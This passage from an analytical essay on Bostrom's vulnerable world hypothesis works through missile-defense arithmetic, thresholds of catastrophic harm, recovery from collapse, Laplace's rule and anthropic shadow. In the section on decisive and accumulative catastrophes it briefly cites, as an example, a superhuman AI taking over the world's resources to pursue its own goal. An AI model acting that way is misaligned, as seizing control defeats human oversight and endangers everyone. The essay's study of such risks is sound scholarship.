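*The Adversarial Discount* (2026) gives a reason why more investment might help defenders less than Garfinkel and Dafoe's model suggests. It compares how much one more unit of AI investment helps each side. In its model, attackers' AI strengthens their attacks and also weakens the protection defenders get from their own AI. The second effect is zero when defenders have no AI and grows as they rely on it more. A defender can therefore start with an advantage and lose some of it by investing. Who ends up safer depends on each side's gain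 from one more unit, but also on costs and on how each side responds.

Spending on defense can also discourage attacks. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) models an attacker who first matches a defender's growing investment, then cuts back as attacks become less profitable, and finally gives up when the defender's spending reaches the "price of deterrence". This is encouraging for protection against thieves, but a member of the apocalyptic residual who wants destruction no matter what they lose would not stop when attacks became unprofitable.

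### Nuclear weapons and missile defense

Missile defense probably fails the condition that a defender can cover every point. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider a warship that fires its own missiles at incoming ones. If the attacker launches A missiles and the defender fires D interceptors, divided evenly among them, then

expected number of hits = Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

where P is the chance that an interceptor destroys its target and Q is the chance that a missile that gets through hits the ship. If both sides double their missiles, the expected number of hits doubles too. A defender could escape this only by surrounding the ship with a wall of interceptors, and those would probably get in one another's way. Garfinkel and Dafoe think drones might do better, because they could hover around a target and coordinate their movements, but they are far from certain of it.

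The same formula shows why cities are hard to protect from nuclear missiles. Suppose each interceptor has an 80 per cent chance of success, defenders fire two at every warhead, and every warhead that gets through hits a city. If the attacker launches 100 warheads, four get through on average. If it launches 1,000, 40 get through, even though the defenders fire ten times as many interceptors. Firing four interceptors at each of the 1,000 warheads reduces the average to 1.6, which could still mean losing a city or two. The formula assumes that interceptors fail independently, so a decoy that worked against all of them would make the results much worse.

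Nuclear states relied on a different kind of countermeasure, deterrence, which threatens an attacker with retaliation instead of stopping the attack. Deterrence requires weapons that can survive a first strike. Bostrom reports a common view among nuclear strategists that both superpowers had reasonably secure forces by the mid-1960s, largely because missile submarines were hard to find. The Soviet Union had tested its first bomb in 1949, so it took about fifteen years for both sides to reach that point. During those years, American war plans leaned much more toward striking first in a crisis than they did later.

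Some of these countermeasures created new dangers. The United States briefly kept nuclear bombers constantly in the air, which was expensive and increased the risk of an accidental or unauthorized attack. Missiles in hardened silos were more likely to survive a first strike, but a country with enough of them might be able to destroy the other side's forces by striking first. Submarines might also become easier to track, which could make a successful first strike possible again.

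Deterrence is a good example of a countermeasure that a danger prompted, since fear of each other led both superpowers to fund it. But it works only against enemies who have something to lose and whom the defender can identify. It would do little against easy nukes, because an attacker who is anonymous or willing to die has no reason to fear retaliation.

### Programs that put defense first

If countermeasures do not reliably arrive in time, people can work on them deliberately. *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) proposes that research funders, regulators and philanthropists do this, especially for synthetic biology and artificial intelligence. Its working-paper version cites low-emission energy as a precedent, since governments and others have deliberately advanced it ahead of alternatives that do more damage to the climate.

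Low-emission energy is a somewhat easier case because it replaces a harmful technology instead of defending against it. A power company can switch from coal to solar panels and still sell electricity. But someone who wants a weapon because it is destructive will not accept a harmless substitute, so defenders need protection that works without the attacker's cooperation.

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has a similar program called "d/acc", which *d/acc* (2025) defines as "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". He wants to speed up technology in general, but especially technology that helps people defend themselves rather than harm others. He shares Tabarrok's enthusiasm for progress, but does not expect undirected progress to supply enough protection. Devcon's *d/acc closing panel* (2024) was part of a one-day summit whose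 topics included biodefense, secure cryptography, decentralized AI and physical resilience. According to 80,000 Hours, the startup incubator Entrepreneur First launched a program inspired by Buterin's essay.

Defenses that work against many threats are especially useful because nobody can foresee every danger. A vaccine usually protects against one disease, which its designers must know in advance. Filters that clean the air in buildings could reduce the spread of many airborne diseases, including unidentified ones. Filters installed in advance can provide some protection from the first day instead of after years of development. Bostrom also recommends air filtration. But filters would not stop a disease that spread through food or water, and no single defense covers every possible black ball.

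Companies may also invest too little in such protection. Somebody who installs air filters pays the full cost, but people elsewhere also benefit because fewer visitors carry the disease home. Private buyers will therefore buy less than society needs, so a defense-first program may need public money even if independent companies do the engineering.

A program to develop defensive technology might make conflict between states worse if it only partly succeeds. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defense has a large advantage, because a few weapons are enough to keep the peace. A large advantage for offense makes war likely, but the wars tend to be small, quick and less destructive. The states do worst in between, where they need large arsenals to deter attacks and any war is large. Defensive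 technology that reduced a strong offensive advantage to a moderate one could therefore leave both states worse off.

This result applies to states that weigh the costs of war, so it is most relevant to a Type-2a vulnerability. In the easy-nukes case, where individuals can devastate cities, attackers don't need large armies and may not care what a war would cost. A partial defense that halved the rate of catastrophic use from 0.05 to 0.025 a year would reduce the risk over ten years of exposure from 39 to 22 per cent. With only this partial defense, the risk would still rise to about 92 per cent over a century.

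## Black balls and degrees of harm

A defense that halves the deaths from a weapon may turn a black ball gray, depending on how much harm a technology must do to count as black. The literal urn doesn't set this threshold, because every ball in it is clearly black or not, and has the same color no matter who draws it.

This assumption faces two objections. The first is that harm comes in degrees, so calling a ball "black" requires choosing a cutoff. The second is that the harm depends on the society that draws the ball. A precise cutoff answers only the first objection. Earthquakes illustrate both. The number of "major" earthquakes depends on the minimum magnitude chosen, and two earthquakes of equal magnitude can do very different damage if one strikes a city of weak brick houses and the other a city built to withstand it.

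### Where Bostrom drew the line

Bostrom's threshold for devastation is the death of 15 per cent of humanity, or the loss of more than half of world GDP for over a decade, although his informal definition of a black ball sounds absolute. He had no standard figure to adopt. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of research on such risks, notes that even "global catastrophic risk" lacks a single precise definition.

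Leaving the semi-anarchic default condition might require mass surveillance or a world government, and people have reasonable objections to both. Bostrom set the threshold of harm by asking how bad a catastrophe would have to be to outweigh those objections, and concluded that something well short of extinction would be enough. People who distrust government surveillance would presumably accept much more of it if that were the only way to prevent the occasional destruction of a whole region. People who value national sovereignty might still prefer a world government to a nuclear holocaust.

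Both figures exceed anything in modern experience. According to Bostrom, 15 per cent is more than double the share of humanity killed by the First World War, the Spanish flu and the Second World War combined. World output fell by an estimated 15 per cent or less in the Great Depression and mostly recovered within a few years.

The two halves of the definition differ in severity. Fifteen per cent of today's population is about 1.2 billion people. An economy growing by 3 per cent a year doubles in about 23 years, so losing half of world output would return the economy to its level of 23 years earlier. The definition would count a world as devastated if it stayed at that level for eleven years and then recovered, even if few people died, but not if a plague killed 14 per cent of humanity and spared the economy.

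Bostrom also describes a version of the hypothesis limited to existential catastrophe, meaning the extinction of intelligent life that originated on Earth or the permanent loss of its potential. A technology that by default killed 3 billion people would make the ordinary hypothesis true. The existential version also requires that the survivors could never recover, so it is less likely to be true. Bostrom thinks technology probably endangers civilization more than natural hazards do, but he finds this less clear for devastation than for existential catastrophe.

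### How the line sets the number of black balls

The simplest calculation of survival needs p, the share of balls that are black, and p has no value until somebody chooses a threshold. Suppose that the number of technologies exceeding a given harm falls in proportion to that harm:

number of technologies that do at least harm h = C / h

where C is a constant. If two technologies would each kill at least 15 per cent of humanity, then 20 would kill at least 1.5 per cent, and 200 would kill at least 0.15 per cent. Lowering the threshold from 15 to 1.5 per cent therefore gives ten times as many black balls, though nothing in the urn has changed. A tenfold rise in p, from 0.01 to 0.1 per cent, is enough to cut the chance of surviving 5,000 draws from about 61 per cent to 0.7 per cent.

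The proportional rule is an assumption, since nobody has a list of future technologies from which to estimate the real relationship. If the number of technologies fell with the square of the harm, the lower threshold would include 100 times as many as the higher one, and if it fell with the square root, only about three times as many.

A count of black balls also leaves out the harm from less destructive technologies, which could be large. Under the proportional rule, 18 technologies would each kill between 1.5 and 15 per cent of humanity, and 180 would each kill between 0.15 and 1.5 per cent, but none of these would be a black ball by Bostrom's definition. If each did its damage once, the 18 would kill as many people in total as the 180, because each of the 18 would do about ten times as much harm.

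### Ease of use and destructiveness

Bostrom himself reasons in degrees when he describes Type-1 vulnerabilities, in which individuals or small groups can cause mass destruction. The more destructive a single use is, the harder the technology can be to use and still make the world vulnerable. He compares three cases:

- In "very easy nukes", almost anybody can build a portable thermonuclear weapon at the kitchen sink in an afternoon. This is clearly a vulnerability.
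- In "moderately easy nukes", five semi-skilled people need a year to build one bulky device of a few kilotons. This might not be a vulnerability, because most cities would probably escape.
- In "moderately easy bio-doom", a similar team also needs a year, but releasing its product at a single point kills billions. This is a vulnerability, because one success anywhere is enough.

The second and third cases are equally difficult for the attackers and differ only in how many people one attack kills. The number of attackers needed to kill 15 per cent of today's population is as follows.

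| Deaths that one attacker can cause | Attackers needed to kill 1.2 billion people |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 1,200 |
| 10 million | 120 |
| 100 million | 12 |
| 1 billion | 2 |
| Everyone | 1 |

Each attacker only has to want the destruction and be able to cause it. The attackers do not have to cooperate or even know of one another.

Bostrom treats the five rows as roughly equally likely, given a technology that lets an average person kill at least a million people. This is a prior (a probability assigned before any specific evidence) that is roughly uniform over orders of magnitude. He uses it to judge how much safer the world would be if half as many people were willing to destroy civilization. He suggests that the risk from Type-1 technologies would more plausibly fall by 5 or 10 per cent than by half.

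He does not show the arithmetic, but a simple model gives similar figures. Suppose that 1,200 people would use such a weapon, and that the number of attackers needed for devastation could be anything from 1 to 1,200, with equal probability for each order of magnitude. Halving the group to 600 helps only if devastation requires more than 600 attackers. The range from 600 to 1,200 covers about 0.30 orders of magnitude (log 2) out of about 3.08 (log 1,200), so the risk falls by about 10 per cent. If the range ran from one to a million, with a million willing attackers, halving the group would reduce the risk by 5 per cent.

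Persuading 90 per cent of the 1,200 would cut the risk by only about a third, because the remaining 120 could still use the more destructive weapons. The result depends heavily on the prior. If every whole number from 1 to 1,200 were equally likely, halving the group would halve the risk.

The prior also affects how much the position of the line matters. If total deaths, and not just deaths per attacker, were spread evenly over the orders of magnitude between 1 million and 8 billion, about 21 per cent of these technologies would kill more than 1.2 billion people and about 47 per cent would kill more than 120 million. Lowering the line tenfold would therefore only roughly double the count. Bostrom offers the prior as a reasonable guess under wide uncertainty, so it cannot establish that this flatter curve, rather than the proportional rule, is correct.

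### The same technology in different societies

The second objection is that a technology can have very different colors for different people, even if everyone agrees on the threshold. European ocean travel, Bostrom's own example, enriched the countries that developed it, but the same ships and weapons were ruinous for the indigenous peoples of the Americas.

Much of the difference lay in the societies themselves. Smallpox and other diseases that the ships brought killed far more people in the Americas than European weapons did, because the population had no immunity from earlier exposure. Estimates of the deaths vary widely, but suppose that 55 million of 60 million people there died in the century after 1492, when the world's population was about 500 million. The Americas would have lost more than 90 per cent of their people, but humanity only 11 per cent. A catastrophe can therefore kill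 nearly everybody on two continents and still fall below a threshold based on the world's population.

A ball's color can also depend on what people want. Bostrom remarks that a technology that rewards whoever strikes first would be much less alarming if the rivals felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. For a Type-2b vulnerability, he imagines an action that saves each person who takes it a small share of their income, but devastates civilization if half the world takes it. He thinks a saving of less than 1 per cent might be enough to tempt half of humanity. If the action saved 1.5 per cent, the same technology would devastate a society in which most people give in at 1 per cent, but not one in which most people hold out until 2 per cent.

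The vulnerable world hypothesis partly allows for this objection, because it specifies a society in the semi-anarchic default condition. A technology can have a definite color for that kind of society even if it has none in isolation. But the condition covers a wide range of societies. The worlds of 1950 and today both fit it, although they differ in medicine, wealth, trade and the number of nuclear states. New defenses can also change a ball's color even if governance stays the same.

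If a society becomes sturdier or more fragile as it draws, p, the chance that a draw is black, changes too. Suppose that p is 0.1 per cent for the first 1,000 draws and then halves with every further 1,000 because the society is becoming sturdier. The expected number of black balls is then 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 and so on, which never exceeds 2. The chance of never drawing one approaches about 14 per cent as draws continue, whereas with a fixed p it approaches zero. A society that was becoming more fragile would face a rising p and be ruined sooner. Bostrom's claim that a civilization which continues research will eventually draw a black ball therefore needs the further assumption that p does not fall too quickly.

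### Recovery as a second scale

Catastrophes differ in how long their damage lasts as well as in how much damage they do at once. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) adopts the philosopher Toby Ord's definition of an existential risk as one that threatens either human extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive. By this definition, a collapse that kills most of humanity is an existential catastrophe only if humanity never recovers.

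Societies have recovered from severe losses. The researcher Luisa Rodriguez cites estimates that the Black Death killed between 23 and 60 per cent of Europeans in the fourteenth century. Because the plague left fields, tools and buildings intact, survivors may have had up to twice the resources they had before. Some historians think the resulting high wages helped cause the industrial revolution.

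After the depopulation of the Americas, by contrast, the survivors faced repeated epidemics and conquest by people who took their land, and many of their societies never regained independence. Recovery evidently depends on what the catastrophe leaves behind and on who else is present. After a global collapse, there would be no outsiders to conquer the survivors or send them help.

Rodriguez tried to estimate the chance of recovery in a draft written between October 2019 and April 2020. She drew on conversations with Haydn Belfield, who wrote a chapter on collapse, recovery and existential risk in the collection *How Worlds Collapse*. She assumed a pessimistic case in which survivors lose industry and farming and return to hunting and gathering. She argued that farming should reappear if the climate allows it, because people in several regions developed it independently after the last glacial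 period.

Industry is less certain, because the industrial revolution happened only once. This might mean its causes are very rare, or only that it spread so quickly that nobody had time to start another. Some historians think ancient Rome and Song dynasty China came close. Rodriguez's best guess was that the right conditions would arise about 10,000 years after farming returned, with a 90 per cent range of 500 to 30,000 years. A more pessimistic version gave an average of 90,000 years.

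She then reduced these times because survivors would inherit books, machines and scrap metal, although they would find fewer easily accessible natural resources. This gave a hopeful range of 100 to 3,700 years and a pessimistic one of 1,000 to 33,000. Finally, she asked whether a natural disaster might kill everybody first. From the long survival of the genus *Homo*, she put the chance of natural extinction at 1 in 870,000 a year. For a recovery that takes T years, this implies

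chance of surviving until recovery = e^(−T/870,000)

The result is about 99.99 per cent for 100 years and 96 per cent for 33,000, close to her own range of 97 to 99.99 per cent.

These figures are high mostly because the formula counts only natural extinction, which amounts to assuming that recovery will happen if people survive long enough. Rodriguez warns that parts of the draft are likely to be substantially wrong, and she now thinks permanent stagnation is more likely than she did when she wrote it. Her main reason is that extreme climate change could make farming much harder for hundreds of thousands of years.

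Having enough survivors may be a smaller problem. Luisa Rodriguez's research suggests that catastrophes often leave some regions largely unaffected, and that as few as 300 people could eventually restore the population (Wiblin and Harris, 2021, *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*). Growing at 1 per cent a year, 300 people would become 8 billion in about 1,700 years. At 0.1 per cent, which is closer to the growth of early farming societies, this would take about 17,000 years.

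Recovery from a black ball, unlike recovery from the Black Death, may restore the danger. The survivors of easy nukes, for example, would eventually be able to make the weapon again. If a civilization has a 97 per cent chance of recovering from each collapse, but the same weapon brings it down every time, it has only about an even chance of recovering 23 times in a row. A technology that at first causes a recoverable collapse could therefore still cause an existential catastrophe in the long run.

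### Decisive and accumulative catastrophes

Ord describes a true existential catastrophe as "the decisive moment of human history", and a black ball fits that description well. Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive catastrophes from accumulative ones. In a decisive catastrophe, an abrupt, large-scale event kills everybody or causes an unrecoverable decline. Her example is an artificial intelligence far more capable than people that takes over the world's resources to pursue its own goal. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller disruptions gradually weaken a society until one more shock causes a collapse from which it cannot recover.

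She illustrates the accumulative kind with a scenario set in 2040. AI-generated propaganda has destroyed trust, automation has caused mass unemployment, and insecure household devices have given criminals a way into essential networks. A cyberattack then cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and governments that no longer trust one another drift into war. No single application of AI would have caused this. Manheim's fragile world hypothesis describes a similar danger from technology in general.

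Whether such damage accumulates depends on how quickly a society repairs it. Suppose that each shock destroys 10 per cent of a society's original capacity, and people restore 1 percentage point a year. If shocks come every 20 years, the society recovers fully each time. If they come every five years, it loses half its original capacity in 50 years, though the shocks are no larger. Kasirzadeh expects accumulated damage to weaken repair as well, which would speed up the decline.

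A threshold for single events can miss this pattern. If eleven disasters in a row each kill 1.5 per cent of the remaining population, and births don't replace the dead in between, the total loss is just over 15 per cent, but no single disaster comes close to Bostrom's threshold. His Type-2b vulnerability does allow many small harms to add up, but it concerns many people taking the same kind of damaging action, whereas Kasirzadeh's disruptions are of different kinds and make one another worse.

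She considers the objection that civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is much more closely connected, as the rapid spread of disruption during the COVID-19 pandemic showed. The pandemic is good evidence that damage can spread, but weak evidence that it would be permanent, since world output began growing again within a year. Her reply also conflicts with Rodriguez's expectation that some regions would escape. How far the damage spreads may depend on the danger. A failure of shared computer networks, for example, could reach every rich country at once but hardly affect an isolated farming community.

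Kasirzadeh's scenario is a thought experiment, and she gives no probability for it. She hypothesizes that a modest shock could bring down a weakened society, but the shock she describes is enormous. She acknowledges that researchers still need to model how such disruptions interact and test the models against historical data. Even so, the distinction between decisive and accumulative catastrophes matters for prevention. She recommends central control of the most advanced AI, similar to the control of nuclear weapons, to prevent decisive catastrophes, and a network of bodies that monitor different sectors and share their findings to prevent accumulative ones. A government that looked only for black balls would have no reason to set up that network.

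### A case just below the line

The best defense of a sharp line is that governments have to make yes-or-no decisions. Harm may be continuous, but a parliament either authorizes mass surveillance or does not. On this view, a "black" technology is one bad enough to justify drastic prevention. Doctors draw a similar line when they choose the blood pressure at which to prescribe drugs.

A technology is a gray ball if it would by default kill 14 per cent of humanity, or about 1.1 billion people, and its economic effects also fall just short of Bostrom's threshold. But it is hard to see why somebody who would accept a world government to save 1.2 billion people would refuse it to save 1.1 billion. Bostrom's argument does not require them to refuse. He says that a threshold short of extinction is sufficient to justify drastic measures, which leaves open whether smaller catastrophes would too.

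Bostrom's examples suggest that disasters below his 15 per cent threshold would also justify strong preventive measures. He expects that after easy nukes had ruined a few great cities, the public would strongly support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. Three cities of 10 million people each hold less than half of 1 per cent of humanity. The public would mainly fear further attacks, but even the "occasional region-wide destruction" that he thinks would justify more surveillance could fall far below 15 per cent.

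Where prevention becomes worthwhile depends on its cost and on how well it works. *Democratising Risk* warns of "response risk", the danger that people who study existential risk will recommend measures that do more harm than good. Suppose that universal surveillance, with its risk of tyranny, would be as bad as losing 3 per cent of humanity. On a simple comparison of expected losses, the least severe catastrophe that would justify it is

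minimum harm = cost of prevention / reduction in the chance of catastrophe

If surveillance reduces the chance by 20 percentage points, the minimum is 3 / 0.2, or 15 per cent of humanity, which happens to be Bostrom's figure. The minimum falls to 5 per cent if the reduction is 60 points, and rises to 60 per cent if the reduction is only 5 points. The VWH concerns catastrophes that are extremely likely by default, so effective prevention would greatly reduce the chance. On these assumptions, 15 per cent would be a cautious threshold, and the technology that kills 14 per cent would easily justify surveillance.

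Preventive measures also vary in severity. Bostrom mentions that a government might keep weakly suspected people away from dangerous materials instead of jailing them, or require only those on a list of "individuals of heightened concern" to wear surveillance devices. These measures are less burdensome, so smaller harms can justify them. A government that reserved them for black balls would never use them against the technology that kills 14 per cent, or against one that kills 5.

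## Whether the urn model can be tested

The urn model and the vulnerable world hypothesis (VWH), which it illustrates, need different kinds of evidence. The model describes how people invent things, so the historical record can contradict it, whereas the VWH is about the future, so history can only make it more or less probable. Whether surveillance or any other drastic measure is justified depends on how likely devastation is without it.

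### Testing the urn as a description of invention

The literal urn model makes testable predictions, and some of them are wrong. For example, if inventors were equally likely to draw any ball from a vast urn, they would independently make the same discovery far less often than they do. Bostrom's amended urn is harder to test, because he does not say how many balls have strings between them or how strongly the strings pull. Any order of inventions would fit some arrangement of strings, so no actual order can count against the model.

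Other urn models are less vague. The triggering urn of Tria and colleagues, for example, implies a rate of novelty that researchers can compare with real records. Ćirković accepts that balls in an urn may be a good model for philosophical thought experiments, but he doubts that they are more than a very crude model of the real world.

A reader in the online discussion *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis by Bostrom* argued that the urn model is as absurd as an "urn of literature", in which most books are harmless but some combination of words might drive masses of readers to suicide or murder. The deadly book seems absurd because people have read millions of books and know roughly what words can do to them, but they also know that a single bomb can destroy a city. The comparison does show that an urn can make any danger sound possible, so the case for a black ball has to come from knowledge about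 technology.

### What safe draws can refute

Bostrom's informal version of the vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. Drawing a black ball would confirm this, but safe draws can't refute it unless people empty the urn. Karl Popper held that a scientific theory must rule out something people could observe. By that standard, only the opposite claim, that the urn holds no black balls, is scientific, because a single black ball would refute it.

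A claim that nobody can refute may still be true and important. Searching the bedroom cannot refute the claim that there is a snake in the house, but it can show that the bedroom is safe. Researchers can likewise test claims about a small part of the urn, as physicists did in 1946 when they studied whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere. They can also confirm a danger without a catastrophe. In the easy-nukes story, Szilard realizes how vulnerable the world is before anybody has built a bomb.

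### Whether the hypothesis is true by definition

The precise version of the VWH is even harder to refute. "At some point" sets no deadline, so a thousand safe years would be compatible with it. "Extremely likely" allows for a lucky escape, and Bostrom does not say over what period the devastation must be likely. The period matters because a 1 per cent chance each year adds up to 63 per cent over a century and 95 per cent over three centuries.

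Critics could call the vulnerable world hypothesis circular because of the words "sufficiently exits". If a civilization acquires a terrible weapon and survives for centuries, a defender of the hypothesis could say that it must have sufficiently left the semi-anarchic default condition, since it survived. Bostrom's wording makes this reply easy, because he calls a world "stabilized" if it has left that condition in a way that prevents the catastrophe. If "sufficiently" means only "enough to prevent devastation", the hypothesis comes close to saying that devastation will be extremely likely unless something prevents it.

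Even on that reading, the VWH is not true by definition. It still includes the claim that technology will create a danger that needs preventing, which would be false in a world where mass destruction always remained difficult. The circularity matters more for the remedy, because if anything that prevents the danger counts as a sufficient exit, the hypothesis does not imply that the world needs better policing or global governance in particular.

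Defenders could avoid the problem by stating in advance what counts as an exit. They might say, for example, that a country has left the default condition once its police stop 99.9 per cent of attempted mass killings. They could also define "extremely likely" as a chance of at least 95 per cent within fifty years. Somebody might then give a particular weapon a 50 per cent chance of being a black ball, and see fifty years pass without either an exit or devastation. That outcome had at most a 5 per cent chance if the weapon was a black ball. If the outcome was certain for a weapon that was not a black ball, the probability that this weapon is one falls from 50 per cent to less than 5. This would be strong evidence that the weapon is not a black ball, but somebody might still invent a worse weapon later.

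Ćirković finds a different kind of circularity in the condition that "technological development continues". He calls the phrase ambiguous and argues that Bostrom's picture of undirected invention is itself close to semi-anarchic. A defender of the VWH can reject a civilization that develops everything except the black balls as a counterexample on either reading of the phrase. If "continues" means that people pursue every possible line of research, the civilization does not meet the condition. If it means only that research goes on in general, the civilization does meet the condition, but the defender can say that such reliable control of research is an exit from semi-anarchy.

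Manheim argues that harmless technologies can together make a civilization fragile. If he is right, even a proof that no single technology is fatal would not refute the vulnerable world hypothesis (VWH). He thinks such a proof is implausible and grants it only for the sake of argument. His own fragile world hypothesis is easier to challenge, because researchers can study whether new technology is making farming or transport less resilient. But a few decades of growing resilience would not refute it if the trend could later reverse.

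A narrower forecast would be easier to test, such as "By 2060, five people with $100,000 will be able to kill a million others, and no defense in use will be able to stop them." If this forecast failed, the VWH could still be true, but a long series of such failures would be a reason to doubt it.

### Laplace's rule of succession

Safe draws cannot show that the urn has no black balls, but they may show that the next draw is unlikely to be black. The usual starting point is a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace published in 1774. Suppose that before any draws, every possible share of black balls from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely. This assumption is called a uniform prior. After n safe draws,

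chance that the next ball is black = 1 / (n + 2)

The chance is about 1 per cent after 100 safe inventions and 0.01 per cent after 10,000.

Laplace illustrated his rule with the sunrise. According to *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), he believed the Earth was 5,000 years old and that the sun had therefore risen 1,826,213 times. The rule gave a 1 in 1,826,215 chance that it would not rise the next day. He immediately added that this applied only to someone who knew nothing else about why the sun rises.

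The rule gives silly answers when people ignore that warning. It gives a ten-year-old an 11 in 12 chance of surviving another year, and an 80-year-old a better chance, 81 in 82. The rule fails here because the risk of death changes with age, and the risk from invention may change too. Thousands of years of safe pots and looms are little evidence of how safe engineered viruses will be. *Limitations of Laplace's Rule of Succession* likewise objects that the rule assumes independent trials, although progress may make some events more likely over time.

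### The problem of counting inventions

The rule also requires n, the number of past inventions, which nobody knows. Downes's historical chart has 1,919 technologies, which would give the next one about a 0.05 per cent chance of being black. Jansen's dataset has 6 million scientific contributions, which would give the next one a chance of about 1 in 6 million. Both figures can be right, because a contribution is a much smaller step than a technology.

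But different ways of counting can give different answers to the same question, as Sevilla and Erdil (2022) show in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*. They imagine two seismologists in a region that has had no earthquakes for ten years. One treats the decade as a single trial and finds a 67 per cent chance that the next decade will also be quiet, while the other treats it as ten one-year trials and finds a 52 per cent chance. The seismologists disagree because they started from different priors. Before seeing any data, the first gave a quiet decade a 1 in 2 chance and the second gave it a 1 in 11 chance.

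A similar problem arises when somebody tries to estimate the risk over the next century. If there have been n safe draws and m more are coming, then with a uniform prior

chance of at least one black ball = m / (n + m + 1)

When past and future inventions are both numerous, only the ratio of future inventions to past ones matters. That ratio depends on how we measure the amount of invention.

| Measure of invention | Next century compared with the past | Chance of a black ball in the next century |
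|---|---|---|
| Years since farming began, about 10,000 | 1 per cent as much | 1% |
| Years since the start of the industrial revolution, about 250 | 40 per cent as much | 28% |
| Number of inventions, if the yearly total has always grown by 2 per cent | 6.2 times as much | 86% |

All three estimates use the same record of safe inventions.

### How much the prior decides

If the number of inventions doubles, the rule of succession gives about a 50 per cent chance of a black ball (exactly 50 per cent for n + 1 further draws after the first n), whether the doubling is from 100 to 200 or from 10,000 to 20,000. Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023) explain in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* that this follows from the uniform prior, which gives zero probability to there never being an exception, so anyone who uses this prior to estimate whether the urn holds a black ball has already assumed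 that it does.

The mathematician Augustus De Morgan noticed the problem in 1847. If 100 cases have all turned out the same way and 1,000 remain, the odds are 1,000 to 101 against all the rest being the same. He thought people usually have other knowledge that justifies more confidence. Zabell (1989) prefers to start with a finite version of the rule, because the infinite one can mislead. In an urn of N balls, n safe draws leave a chance of (n + 1) / (N + 1) that none of the balls is black. With a million balls and 10,000 safe draws, this chance is about 1 per cent. It is low mainly because the rule treats every number of black balls, from none to a million, as equally likely at the start.

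There are good reasons to reject the uniform prior. *Rethinking Laplace's Rule of Succession* points out that it makes a success rate between 0 and 0.0001 no more likely than one between 0.3456 and 0.3457, although many real processes rarely succeed. The uniform prior would also have given the first stone tool a 50% chance of destroying its inventors.

In 1932 the biologist J. B. S. Haldane proposed starting with a 50 per cent chance that there are no exceptions at all, and spreading the other 50 per cent evenly over every possible rate. Applied to the urn, this gives

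chance of at least one black ball in m more draws = 1 / (n + 2) × m / (n + m + 1)

The table shows the chance of drawing a black ball while the number of inventions doubles.

| Initial probability that the urn has no black balls | After 100 safe inventions | After 10,000 safe inventions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (Laplace) | 50% | 50% |
| 1% | 25% | 0.5% |
| 50% (Haldane) | 0.5% | 0.005% |

Even a 1 per cent initial chance that the urn contains no black balls makes a large difference. But the estimated risk now depends again on how inventions are counted. With Haldane's prior, a historian could reduce it a hundredfold by counting each invention as a hundred smaller ones.

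Sevilla and Erdil suggest a formula that does not depend on how finely people divide time. After T years without an event, the chance of another t years without one is 1 / (1 + t/T). The chance of an event in the next T years is therefore 50 per cent. They warn that the formula is a poor guide when there is good reason to expect a long wait.

The choice of prior matters less when there are more events to learn from. Sevilla and Erdil estimate the chance that Chile would have no very large earthquake between 2022 and 2030. From the last three such earthquakes, their method gives 38 per cent and Laplace's rule, applied month by month, gives 24 per cent. From the last fourteen, their method gives 44 per cent and Laplace's rule, applied year by year, gives 40 per cent. The choice of prior matters more for black balls, because none has been drawn and civilization cannot safely draw one to gather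 data.

### What survivors can learn from survival

The record of safe inventions might also mislead us, because if a black ball had killed everyone, nobody would be here to count it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that this effect makes people underestimate natural dangers such as asteroid impacts and huge volcanic eruptions.

Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance of such an eruption in some period, and humanity has a 10 per cent chance of surviving one. Of 1,000 planets like the Earth, 500 have an eruption, and people survive on 50 of those. People are therefore left on 550 planets, and only 50 of these, or 1 in 11, have an eruption in their past. The true chance is 5.5 times as high as the survivors' records suggest. If P is the chance of a catastrophe and Q the chance of surviving it, the general formula is

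true chance / share of survivors who find one in their past = (1 − P + PQ) / Q

The error is larger for deadlier events. For events that nobody could survive, Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we "should have no confidence" in estimates based on history. If this applied to invention, humanity's safe record would provide no evidence about black balls that cause extinction.

Thomas (2024) rejects this reasoning in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*. He imagines Jack, who lives on Earth, and Jill, who lives on Mars, where there is no risk of extinction. Jill studies Earth's history, sees that life there has survived for a very long time, and reasonably concludes that fatal eruptions are rare. Jack knows the same history. He also knows that he is Jack and not Jill, but that isn't evidence about volcanoes, so he should reach the same conclusion.

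The figure of 5.5 tells us what survivors would see if we already knew the true chance. Jack has the opposite problem, because he knows what happened and wants to find the chance. Suppose n periods have included k eruptions, and people survived them all. Then

chance of that exact history = P^k × (1 − P)^(n − k) × Q^k

The chance of surviving appears only in Q^k, which is the same for every value of P, so it gives no reason to prefer a high value of P to a low one. The best-supported value is k/n, the frequency of eruptions in Jack's records. If the true chance were 50 per cent, survivors would tend to find eruptions in only about 1 in 11 periods, but life would have a 1 in 156,000 chance of lasting 20 periods, compared with 18 per cent if the true chance were 1 in 11.

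Somebody who fishes with a net that has six-inch holes learns nothing about small fish from catching only large ones, and the case for a correction rests on similar reasoning. But Thomas replies that if somebody had designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, its six-inch holes would be evidence that there were no small ones. In the same way, the fact that anybody is alive to look at the Earth's records is evidence about the risk.

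Thomas expects some philosophers to reject one of his premises, that ordinary reasoning about chances still applies when the outcome affects how many people exist. The online essay *Against Anthropic Shadow* also defends the simple use of historical frequencies, though with a warning that it may have missed something. If Thomas is right, humanity's survival is real evidence that black balls are rare among the kinds of inventions people have already made, but much weaker evidence about new kinds.

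The dispute matters mostly for extinction, because devastation as Bostrom defines it could leave billions of people alive to record it. If an event has a 50 per cent chance of happening and a 99 per cent chance of leaving survivors if it does, the correction factor is only about 1.005. So whichever side is right, we would expect to find devastating inventions in our history if they had been common.

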